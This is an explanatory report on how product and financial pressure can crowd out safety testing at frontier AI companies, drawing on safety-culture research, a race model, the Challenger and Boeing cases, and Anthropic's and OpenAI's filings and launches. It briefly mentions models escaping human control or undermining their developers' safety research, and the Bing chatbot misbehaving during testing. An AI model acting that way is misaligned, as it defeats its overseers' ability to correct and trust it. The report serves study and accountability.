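# Safety culture and product pressure at frontier AI companies

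## What do "safety culture" and "product pressure" mean at an AI company?

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the frontier as models no more than a year behind the state of the art, so the cutoff moves as models improve. These companies say they will test their models for dangerous abilities and hold back any they cannot make safe enough. They also compete to sell those models to customers who can switch to a rival.

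Safety culture means the shared habits, priorities and incentives that determine how much weight safety gets when it conflicts with another goal. Product pressure is the push from competitors, revenue targets, investors and users to ship sooner or more widely. Safety work is crowded out when it loses time, staff, computing power or authority to product work. Product pressure alone doesn't show that this is happening, since any company with something to sell faces it.

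An episode from September 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell safety culture from product pressure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, were both preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic promised that its new models would have 85% fewer safeguard interventions on medical or biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity. OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might flag legitimate work by mistake and slow or stop it. Interruptions annoy paying customers, so Anthropic's promise has clear commercial appeal, but its effect on safety is unclear. Interventions could fall because a filter got better at telling a medical student from a poisoner, or because somebody simply loosened it. Finding out which happened would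 require knowing the share of dangerous requests that get through, as well as the number of interventions.

Anthropic's legal form doesn't settle such conflicts either, because a duty to balance several interests doesn't determine which should give way in a particular week. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares, describes a duty to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

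### One model, from training to release

Suppose a company is training a model called Heron and wants to launch it on 1 June. During training, which takes months on many thousands of chips, the model learns from a vast amount of text and then from practice problems. The staff don't program Heron's abilities individually, so they have to test it to find out what it can do.

They use the company's safety framework to decide what to look for. This is a set of published rules that tie a model's dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework includes capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stricter safeguards. One threshold might be the ability to give a person with basic scientific training real help in making a biological weapon.

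By April, Heron is useful enough that the company's own engineers start writing code with it. This is internal deployment, which means a company uses its own model before releasing it publicly, or without ever doing so. It is easy to overlook because there is no customer or launch event, but Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm without ever reaching an outside user. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic described such a risk to investors in its filing. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including its safety research, so a misbehaving model could undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities into the company's systems and the training of later models. A test in the last week before launch comes too late for risks of this kind, because the company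 is already using the model.

In May the testers report inconclusive results on biology. Heron does well on written questions, but nobody has yet run the slower trial in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with its help. Heron has now reached a release gate, where a model must pass stated safety checks before it can go further. The company must either show that Heron falls below the threshold or put the required safeguards in place. Those might include filters that block dangerous answers and tighter protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A review board, an internal body that examines the safety evidence, then either advises on the release or decides it, depending on the company. If the company's leaders go ahead against the board's advice, that is called an override. On launch day the company publishes its safety report on Heron, known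 as a system card or model card.

If training overruns by three weeks and the 1 June date stays fixed, the lost time comes out of testing, because testing is last. The novice trial needs a month, so the team might drop it, or run it on an April version of Heron and assume that the final version behaves the same way. Either way, the final version misses the check, even though nobody at the company has decided that safety matters less than before.

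### Three jobs that share the name "safety"

People inside and outside these companies use "safety" to refer to at least three jobs. One is preventing catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a weapon capable of mass killing or escaping human control. Another is preventing harm to users, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice or encouraging a distressed person to hurt themselves. A third is securing the models by keeping thieves and saboteurs away from the weights and customers' data.

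Brundage and colleagues divide the subject slightly differently, into misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, information security, and "emergent social phenomena" such as addiction to AI. Misuse and unintended behaviour can each range from trivial to catastrophic, so each category overlaps with both of the first two jobs. Information security matches the third.

How well a company does one of these jobs is weak evidence of how well it does the others. A company can hire hundreds of people to protect teenagers from harmful chats while its biological-weapons testers wait for computing time. It can guard its model weights well and still launch a model that gives dangerous advice. The jobs can also conflict, since tighter security around a model makes it harder to let outside testers examine it.

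People also disagree about what work should count as safety. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of research into industrial disasters and reject talk of AI as a disaster in itself. They argue that it draws attention away from how risk arises in particular systems already in use. Anthropic, by contrast, told prospective shareholders that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Two critics who agree that a company has a poor safety culture may therefore have quite different failures in mind.

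### Where "safety culture" comes from

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts who advise the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the phrase "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster. The phrase caught on before anyone had defined it. The panel tried to fix this in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which defines it as the characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals which establish that nuclear safety issues have overriding priority and "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

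The panel split this into a framework that management must supply and the response of staff who work within it. Most of what it asked of management would apply to an AI company with little rewording. The panel wanted safety to override production and project schedules where necessary, and enough experienced people to do safety work "without undue haste or pressure". It also wanted incentives that don't rest on output alone and, in large organisations, an independent internal unit that monitors safety and reports to senior management.

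The panel also expected every plant operator to say it already did everything on such a list. It reasoned that attitudes are intangible but have visible effects that can be checked, so it added an appendix of well over a hundred questions. These include how often production requirements interfere with scheduled training, how the senior safety manager's standing compares with that of the heads of other functions, and whether managers use a safety-related delay in starting up a plant to show that safety comes first. The panel intended the questions to aid self-examination and warned against treating them as a yes-or-no checklist.

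Researchers on other hazardous industries then tried to say what better and worse cultures look like. The sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organisations by what they do with unwelcome information. In a "pathological" organisation, people hide it and "shoot" the messenger. A "bureaucratic" one tolerates messengers and may ignore the message. A "generative" one trains its messengers, goes looking for bad news and treats failure as a reason to inquire. The psychologist Patrick Hudson, in *Safety Culture*, a 1999 workshop paper, stretched these three types into a ladder of five, which he and colleagues had worked out with the oil and gas industry:

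- Pathological: people care less about safety than about not being caught.
- Reactive: safety becomes a hot issue after an accident, and managers put failures down to individual workers, who need to be taught to follow the procedures.
- Calculative (Westrum's "bureaucratic"): there are procedures, risk calculations and plenty of statistics, but little follow-up.
- Proactive: managers go out and look for problems, and the workforce has a say.
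- Generative: safety is part of all the work, and people keep up a "chronic unease" even when nothing has gone wrong for a long time.

Hudson would reserve the term "safety culture" for organisations that have got past the calculative stage, at which an organisation can have an impressive safety record but still treat safety as an add-on. An AI company's safety frameworks, capability thresholds and system cards belong to that stage. They are worth having, because Hudson thinks no organisation can skip it, but a company could have all of them and remain at this middle stage, without a safety culture in Hudson's sense. Companies can also slip back from a stage they have reached. In a later talk hosted by Safe Work Australia, the national workplace-safety body, Hudson compared organisational culture to snakes and ladders.

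The ladder is more useful for describing safety cultures than for measuring them. Many case studies fit it, but fewer studies have tested it systematically. In medicine, some studies found a link between type of culture and patient safety, and others did not.

Kroll and colleagues warn that engineers tend to treat safety culture like an operating system, which a company can install and then rely on. They borrow the image from the sociologist Susan Silbey. An official critic appointed to question each launch, for example, can create the appearance of scrutiny without changing anything if they lack independence, information or influence over the decision. Experiments with devil's advocates, which Kroll and colleagues cite, found limited effects when the dissent was not authentic or when colleagues saw it as a procedural exercise.

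On their account, it matters whether the organisation agreed beforehand to treat a certain kind of concern as decisive. Otherwise people reargue the matter each time, under deadline pressure. A junior pilot can overrule a senior one only if the airline has already accepted that it will sometimes lose money to avoid a crash. A release gate is an advance agreement of this kind, provided that nobody can quietly change it when a launch is due.

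### What would count as crowding out

The nuclear panel's method of looking for evidence of attitudes that nobody can observe directly also applies to AI companies. Five kinds of evidence would help show whether product work is displacing safety work, but an investigator would need to rule out an innocent explanation for each.

| Sign | What to look for | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
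| Less testing time | Days between a finished model and its launch; tests that staff skipped or ran only on an earlier version | Automated tests now run faster; the new model differs little from the last |
| Fewer staff | Safety staff as a share of the company; departures; posts left empty | Safety work has moved into product teams |
| Less computing power | The share of chips that safety teams receive, against what the company promised them | Some safety research needs few chips |
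| Overridden advice | Launches against a review board's recommendation, and the reasons on record | The board was wrong, or leaders had newer evidence |
| Weakened rules | Thresholds raised, safeguards removed or promises softened, especially shortly before a launch that the old rules would have blocked | Experience showed that the old rule was badly drawn |

The share of a company's resources that goes to safety is more informative than the total. If a safety team grows by a fifth while the company doubles, it makes up a smaller share of the staff, though the company can truthfully announce that it is hiring. The timing of rule changes matters too. A company that rewrites a rule in a quiet month may have learned something, but the same rewrite needs more explanation if it comes nine days before a launch.

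"Crowding out" also implies that product pressure caused the reduction in testing. The strongest evidence would be a document or witness connecting a particular cut to a particular deadline, rival or revenue target. Kroll and colleagues list some conditions that make such cuts more likely: staff goals that reward releases and growth, safety reviewers without veto power, and talk of an "AI race". These conditions are hazards in the safety engineer's sense, meaning that they could lead to an accident but aren't evidence that one has happened.

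### What outsiders can see

Company documents are the most plentiful source, but the company chooses what goes in them. They include safety frameworks, system cards, blog posts and, since 2026, a share prospectus from Anthropic. Even careful readers can end up grading what a company writes rather than what it does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company 75% for having a strong risk culture, and supports the score with the company's own statement about embedding "risk-aware practices into the daily work" of its staff, which doesn't show that staff work that way. Brundage and colleagues note that readers can rarely judge from public information whether a company has softened or withheld a bad result. Companies that let outside testers in usually do so under private contracts and can influence the timing, the scope and what the testers publish.

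A prospectus is somewhat better, because misleading investors carries legal penalties. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) highlights an unusually direct admission in Anthropic's prospectus that its models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. But companies list risks partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so they have reason to list everything, and Anthropic's list fills 93 of 335 pages. The admission is about what could happen and is not evidence that Anthropic has ever launched a model before its safeguards were ready.

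Leaks to journalists can reveal what a company wants to hide, such as an internal message about a missed test. But the leaker chooses the message and often has a grievance or a faction to serve, and readers can seldom see the rest of the thread. Witnesses who testify under oath are named and can be punished for lying, but they answer only the questions that lawyers or legislators ask, often years later, about meetings that the participants remember differently. Court records can include emails and minutes that people wrote at the time without expecting a judge to read them. These are probably the best evidence of motive, but they become public late, opposing lawyers select them to win a case, and a settlement can keep the rest sealed.

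An employee survey can measure only the aspects of a culture that its designer thought to include. Hudson and Hudson (2021), in *Safety Culture Stories*, call the survey approach "ad hoc and self-fulfilling" and argue that one must know what an organisation does as well as what it says. At an AI company, management also controls access to the staff and may decide whether anyone sees the results.

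The sources are also biased in different directions. A rushed launch leaves unhappy employees, who may leak, resign or testify. When a manager gives the testers another month, outsiders can find almost no evidence of it unless the company announces the delay, in which case they are again relying on a company document.

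## How can commercial incentives crowd out safety work?

One explanation for how commercial incentives crowd out safety work is rivalry between companies, and another is slow change within a single company. Both result in less testing, but they leave different evidence. Because outsiders see only part of what happens inside an AI company, it helps them to know what evidence to expect under each explanation.

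### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a small mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. It has three main ingredients:

- Capability (c) is how good a team is at building AI. Chance fixes it somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Safety (s) is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (total).
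- Enmity (e) is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds. At 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

A team's score is c − s, so a team that adds caution loses an equal amount of speed. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a rival's success is worth 1 − e to a losing team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

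Suppose two fully hostile teams (e = 1) know each other's capability, which is 0.6 for the leader and 0.5 for the follower. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, its score is 0.3. The follower can beat that with a safety level just under 0.2, which gives it nearly a 20% chance of success. It takes that gamble because it would get nothing if it lost. The leader is secure only if it cuts its own safety level to 0.1, which raises its score to 0.5, the most the follower could reach by dropping every precaution. The leader then wins, but with a 90% risk of disaster. If its lead were 0.4 instead of 0.1, the leader could keep a safety level of 0.4, and the risk would fall to 60%.

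When all competitors know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity (e), up to a maximum of 1. If enmity falls to 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives an 80% risk and a lead of 0.4 gives a 20% risk. A small reduction in enmity therefore helps most when the leader is already well ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information about capability increases the risk. In their model, when μ is 1 and two hostile teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the risk is 50%. When both teams know everything, the average risk rises to 67%, because they can see when the race is close. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%. A higher μ lowers the risk in every version of the model, since a team that can win on skill gains less from skimping on safety.

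Every team in the model would hate to cause a disaster, and the teams still end up at 90%, so the result doesn't depend on anyone being reckless or cynical. It does depend on some strong assumptions, though, and the numbers aren't estimates for real companies.

The model assumes a single race with a single winner. OpenAI and Anthropic both earn billions of dollars a quarter, and whichever has the weaker AI system this month loses some customers and tries again, which looks like low enmity. But executives who believe that the first company with self-improving AI will pull away for good may act as if enmity were high, whether or not they are right. The model also assumes that precautions only slow a team down, though in practice some safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. It leaves out customers, courts and regulators, and it gives teams no way to make a binding agreement.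 Finally, it assumes that disaster hurts the winner as much as anyone. A real company might bear only a small part of the harm it causes, which would make matters worse than the model suggests.

If this kind of rivalry is what reduces safety work, companies would put less effort into safety as the gap between them narrowed. A company with a comfortable lead would test at length, then test less as a rival caught up. The leader would cut back as well as the companies behind it, and the cuts would follow news about competitors. A long, costly delay by a company that believed it was about level with a rival would be evidence against this explanation.

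### Drift inside one organisation

An organisation can also lose its safety margin when it isn't responding to a particular rival. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described how this happens in a 1997 paper, *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*. He pictured an organisation as a point moving inside a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, its staff have more work than they can do if it crosses the second, and it has an accident if it crosses the third.

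Managers push the point away from bankruptcy by asking for more output at lower cost, and staff push it away from overwork by finding easier ways to do the job. Both pushes are reasonable, but both move the point towards the accident boundary, which is harder to see than the other two. Managers get a financial report every month and workers know when they are exhausted, but nobody knows exactly where the accident boundary is until the organisation crosses it. Safety campaigns move the point away from that boundary for a while, but the other two pressures never stop, so it tends to drift back once the campaign ends.

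The space shuttle Challenger is the standard case. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of its booster rockets, and the design did not allow for any damage to them. From 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded some of the rings in flight. They studied each case and decided that enough margin remained, and the shuttle kept returning safely. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance": people came to treat a departure from the design as an acceptable risk, then used it as the baseline for judging the next one.

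On the evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the booster's manufacturer recommended against flying in colder weather than on any previous launch. NASA managers challenged their data, the manufacturer's managers reversed the recommendation, and seven people died the next day. Vaughan thought schedule and budget pressure had already shaped what everyone regarded as normal, and she rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. Kroll and colleagues add that people in different teams at NASA and its contractors knew about the failure mode, but nobody put their knowledge together.

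This could happen with Heron, the imaginary model whose testers ran out of time for a month-long trial with novices. Suppose they run the trial on an April version, launch the final one in June, and nothing bad happens. For the next model, they plan from the start to test an earlier version. For the one after that, somebody points to two launches without trouble and asks whether the trial is needed at all. But two such launches are poor evidence about an event that might happen once in a hundred launches, or that might come to light only a year later.

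Boeing faced more direct pressure when it developed the 737 MAX. It was trying to catch up with a fuel-efficient Airbus, and it wanted airlines to be able to switch pilots to the new plane without simulator training. Investigators for a US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required such training. The promise gave Boeing a financial reason to avoid this safety measure. The plane had new software that could push its nose down automatically, and drawing attention to the software would have made a training requirement more likely.

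Kroll and colleagues write that Boeing told regulators the software had performed well in a military tanker, the KC-46. The version in the MAX differed in important ways, and Boeing didn't tell pilots about the differences. Two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year. An AI company takes a similar risk when it justifies a launch with tests of an earlier model, because a difference that looks small to the developers may affect safety.

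Drift and direct pressure should leave different evidence. With drift, the gap between a company's rules and what its staff do would slowly widen, even in months when no competitor is launching anything. Exceptions would outlast the emergencies that justified them, and staff would sincerely say that nobody had ever traded safety for speed. Direct pressure like that at Boeing would leave contracts, targets or messages that connect a missing safeguard to a sum of money or a date.

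### Where the pressure enters an AI company

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the updated share prospectus filed on 2 November, has the clearest public numbers on commercial pressure. The table combines figures from the prospectus reported by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and by Sacra, an investment research firm.

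| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | about 144% | about 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Revenue per dollar spent on compute and infrastructure | $2.08 | $1.72 |

Some of the more alarming numbers in the filing have little to do with product pressure. Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion, but Sacra attributes $21.9 billion of it to non-cash changes, mainly in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. The operating loss includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for a scheme that matches employees' donations. Anthropic also doesn't need to rush launches to avoid bankruptcy. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end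 of September, and NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that it then raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares in November and another $26 billion privately.

Anthropic has agreed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes these commitments as running over the next two decades, with about $121.3 billion going to Google's cloud business. The total is about 13 years of Anthropic's revenue at the third quarter's pace. The company can meet those bills only if it keeps growing quickly. This creates pressure not to postpone a model, because a postponement delays the income from it without necessarily delaying the bills.

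OpenAI faces similar financial pressure, though its published figures are less complete. Augment Pulse's *Anthropic’s S-1 reconstructed from the record*, an investor newsletter article, cites a report that OpenAI's revenue was roughly $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's was about $4.7 billion in the same quarter. NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* gives OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion after a funding round in March, about 37 times its annualised revenue that quarter. Investors who pay that much expect much more growth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That figure comes from a public remark now more than a year old, so it is less reliable than those in Anthropic's filing.

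#### Computing power

A company uses the same kinds of chips to train models, serve customers and run safety experiments. When chips are scarce, the company could sell the time used for safety experiments or use it to train its next model. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing power under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. At such prices, a manager looking for savings will notice any work that brings in no revenue. If scarcity is what limits safety work, safety teams' share of the chips should fall when customer demand surges and recover when new data centres open. If the share stays low after the new capacity arrives, something other than scarcity is keeping it low.

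#### Fundraising

A company raising money has reason to make safety sound inexpensive. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount Anthropic's shares because it is a public benefit corporation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was trying in its prospectus to claim a grand mission while also sounding like a normal company. He concluded that it was downplaying both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

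If commercial incentives crowd out safety work in practice, safety promises should soften in the months before a funding round. Anthropic's conduct after its listing is some evidence against crowding out. Less than two weeks after the listing, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had put off training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) put the delay at six weeks and reported that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work. However, a delay is easier to afford just after raising more than $100 billion.

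The money raised also supports a business plan that, as Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, requires Anthropic's models to help build their successors, or the company will lose to its rivals. Anthropic told investors in the amended filing that it "may imminently meet" its safety framework's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, which would bring extra safety rules into force. If that reading is right, the business plan depends on meeting the condition that triggers those rules. It will therefore be important how the company interprets the definition, and who does the interpreting.

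#### Staff shares

Employees at these companies receive part of their pay in shares. Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…* that Anthropic's listing would leave the average employee with more than $40 million and at least 400 early hires with $100 million or more. If the share price fell 10%, someone with $40 million in shares would lose $4 million on paper. A safety tester who recommends a three-month delay could therefore cost themselves and their colleagues a lot of money.

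Financial incentives are more likely to make people demand stronger evidence for conclusions that would lose them money than to make them knowingly approve a dangerous model. Anthropic appears to have anticipated this problem. Fore reported in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that chief executive Dario Amodei had expressed concern about AI workers putting money before mission, and that the company asked job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Wealth can also make it easier to object, because someone who has already sold $40 million of shares can afford to resign. So if shares distort judgement, objections should be rarest shortly before staff can sell and become more common afterwards.

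#### Usage metrics

Companies can count users, subscriptions and spending every day, but they learn about harm late and incompletely, and they never observe the disasters that a safeguard prevented. Anthropic told investors that its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. That rate is hard to sustain, and every wrongly blocked request makes it harder. Product teams can measure within a week how much a filter reduces usage, while the safety team has to argue for the filter using estimates of the harm it prevents.

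Because the evidence is lopsided, companies will probably loosen filters that annoy large paying customers sooner than filters that don't annoy any particular group, even when the evidence about danger is the same. Anthropic's promise of fewer interruptions to medical and cybersecurity work may be an example.

#### Rivals' launch dates

Customers can switch models quickly, so a company loses revenue if it has the second-best model for a few weeks. Anthropic reported that price cuts introduced with new model versions, together with contractual discounts, reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Mowshowitz attributes its weaker third quarter partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to OpenAI's impressive Astra. When a company sets a launch date in response to a rival, the date is not based on how long testing takes, and testers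 get whatever time is left. If launch dates are causing companies to cut testing, releases should cluster, and the shortest test periods should fall within the clusters. Launch records are needed to establish whether particular companies have cut checks to meet a date.

### Why a company might profit from safety

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from organisations with a strong interest in safe products. According to Sacra, 74% of revenue came from the more than 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 over a year, and about 250 of those spent more than $10 million each. Customers of that size have their own lawyers and security departments, and they answer to regulators. Much of a safety team's work is part of the product they are buying, because a bank won't offer its clients a model that leaks account details or invents policies, and a hospital that has a bad experience can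 take its contract elsewhere.

An accident could also ruin a company. Anthropic listed regulatory intervention and damage to its reputation among the possible consequences of outpacing its own safety measures. Ortutay reports that it also warned about "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI", even one that its own models did not cause. On this view, safety spending protects a company's profits, so neglecting it is a business mistake.

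Suppose that, in the race model, customers' preference for safe products restores half of the speed that a team loses to caution, so the score becomes c − s/2. The hostile leader with a lead of 0.1 could then raise its safety level from 0.1 to 0.2 without falling behind. The leader with a lead of 0.4 could raise its level from 0.4 to 0.8, which would cut its risk of disaster from 60% to 20%. If customers' preference restored all of the lost speed, teams would no longer have to trade speed for safety.

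Customers can reward only the safety they can see. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) distinguishes accidents that harm a product's buyers from accidents that harm other people. Market forces add to the law's deterrent for small risks and for harm to buyers, who can complain, sue and leave. They do much less to deter a catastrophe that mainly harms other people. For example, a company that sells a reliable coding assistant gets no extra orders for ensuring that it can't help bioterrorists.

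Legal liability has a similar gap, because courts can't collect more than a company has. If Anthropic had $250 billion, it would lose no more by causing $1 trillion of damage than by causing $250 billion, so the other $750 billion would give it no financial reason to take extra care. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". Insurance might close part of the gap, since insurers can demand precautions before covering a company. But Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Trout, who works for a company in the AI insurance business, thinks insurers could still make the AI industry safer, but only if governments require carefully designed cover for catastrophic risks.

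AI companies also partly share a reputation. Trout compares the danger to the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, which damaged the standing of the whole nuclear industry. One careless AI company could do the same to its competitors, so it would bear only part of the harm it caused. Safety research has the reverse problem, because one company pays for it upfront and its rivals share the benefit. Each company therefore has reason to spend less on safety than would be best for the industry, even without counting the benefit to the public.

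A company can even lose business because of its reputation for caution. The US government directed its agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects the dispute might lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases.

If commercial incentives mostly support safety, then safety spending should grow as a company wins more business customers, and buyers should write safety requirements into contracts and pay more to suppliers that meet them. Because some harms are more visible than others, a more specific prediction is that privacy, reliability and protection against embarrassing answers should do well under commercial pressure, while work on rare catastrophes at the same company should be short of time and chips.

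### Can one company start a race to the top?

Anthropic's answer to the race model is that a safety-minded company can change what its rivals compete over, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". On this view, a company needs its own frontier models, both to study their dangers and to have any influence. If it then adopts a costly safety practice and still sells well, it shows that the practice is affordable. Customers, regulators and prospective staff then ask why other companies don't do the same. The others copy the practice, and the first company loses its advantage, as intended.

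There is some evidence that AI companies follow each other's example on safety. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Example may not explain all of this, because the British government had asked the leading companies for safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Publishing a framework is also easier than following it. Stronger evidence would be rivals copying practices that reduce their revenue or slow them down, and keeping those practices after the first company relaxes its own.

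The race-to-the-top argument can also justify matching a rival's pace at every step, because a company has to stay near the front for its example to influence others. A company that sincerely believed the argument and one that had found in it a flattering reason to compete would behave alike much of the time. They would differ when a safeguard threatened their place near the front.

Whether rivals follow a good example depends on what they stand to gain by ignoring it. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield analysed this in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Cooperation in their sense means taking proper precautions even though a company could gain by skimping. Some invented payoffs show how their reasoning works:

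| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| We are careful | 10 | 2 |
| We cut corners | 8 | 4 |

Suppose being careful is worth 10 to us if our rival is also careful and 2 if it cuts corners, while cutting corners is worth 8 if the rival is careful and 4 if it isn't. If we think the rival is 70% likely to be careful, being careful is worth 7.6 to us on average and cutting corners is worth 6.8, so we should be careful. Below 50%, cutting corners is worth more. Askell and her co-authors identify five things that make cooperation more attractive, and each changes a number in this example. Greater trust raises the 70%. A larger benefit when both companies are careful raises the 10. Less exposure to harm when only the rival cuts corners raises the 2. A smaller advantage from cutting corners against a careful rival lowers the 8, and a worse outcome when both cut corners lowers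 the 4.

If the 8 becomes 12, a company gains a great deal by rushing past a careful competitor. Cutting corners is then the better choice, however good the companies' intentions and however much they trust each other. Something has to reduce the gain from cutting corners, such as a law, a large customer's contract terms or an agreement whose signatories can check on each other. Companies that face payoffs like these should say publicly that they would slow down if others did, and keep going while they wait. Proposals for a joint slowdown are attempts to change those payoffs.

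## Have companies shortened or skipped safety checks to meet launch dates?

Companies have both shortened and skipped safety checks, but there is good evidence that a launch date was the reason in only one or two cases. OpenAI is involved in most of the known cases. However, several of its former leaders testified under oath in a 2026 trial, and many of its staff have talked to reporters, so the number of known cases is a poor guide to which company is most careless.

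### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint review board, the Deployment Safety Board, in 2021. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that models above certain capability thresholds went to this board "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment", and gave GPT-4 as an example.

In late 2022, before GPT-4 was public, Microsoft tested a Bing chatbot on users in India. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* describes a public test that November in which the chatbot already had the faults that made it notorious the following February, when it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Outsiders didn't know at the time which model the chatbot ran on, and a Microsoft statement quoted by Semafor didn't settle the question. It said the company had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late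 2020.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that the Indian test had used an early version of GPT-4 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved any OpenAI model, but conceded that he was right after the newspaper published the story.

Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI board member, testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, which went to trial in 2026. According to a Business Insider court report, reposted by SarkariForms as *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, she said Altman had wrongly claimed to have legal advice that a model called GPT-4 Turbo could launch in India without the safety board's review. The report probably combines two incidents, because the Indian test took place in 2022 and OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo only in November 2023.

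Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave similar evidence. She testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting…*).

Two witnesses said under oath that Altman misrepresented whether a model needed review. The sworn evidence about the Indian test itself is weaker, and Microsoft's reluctant concession is better evidence than anything the jury heard about it. Musk's lawyer raised the test in a question to an expert on non-profit law, and the judge had told jurors that lawyers' questions aren't facts. The Mendocino Voice (2026) adds that the expert was giving opinions on facts the lawyer still hoped to prove, including that GPT-4 Turbo had been released without a safety review.

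Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the Board", according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courtroom. Windows Central reported that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations about India. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide who was telling the truth about the safety board.

Microsoft launched the chatbot more widely in February 2023 and then limited conversations to five turns to stop it misbehaving. Fortune (2023) also reported that users in India had already run into similar problems, so the test had revealed a real fault months before. Whoever received those complaints either didn't pass them on or didn't think they justified a delay.

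### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Under its new Preparedness Framework, the company had to test the model for catastrophic risks before releasing it. In July, The Washington Post reported that the safety team had squeezed those tests into one week. Three people told the paper that staff felt pressured to meet a date that OpenAI's leaders had already set, and that the company had sent invitations to the launch party before testing began. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process."

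A member of OpenAI's preparedness team told the Post that the week had been long enough to complete the tests, but that the company was rethinking how it did them. A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

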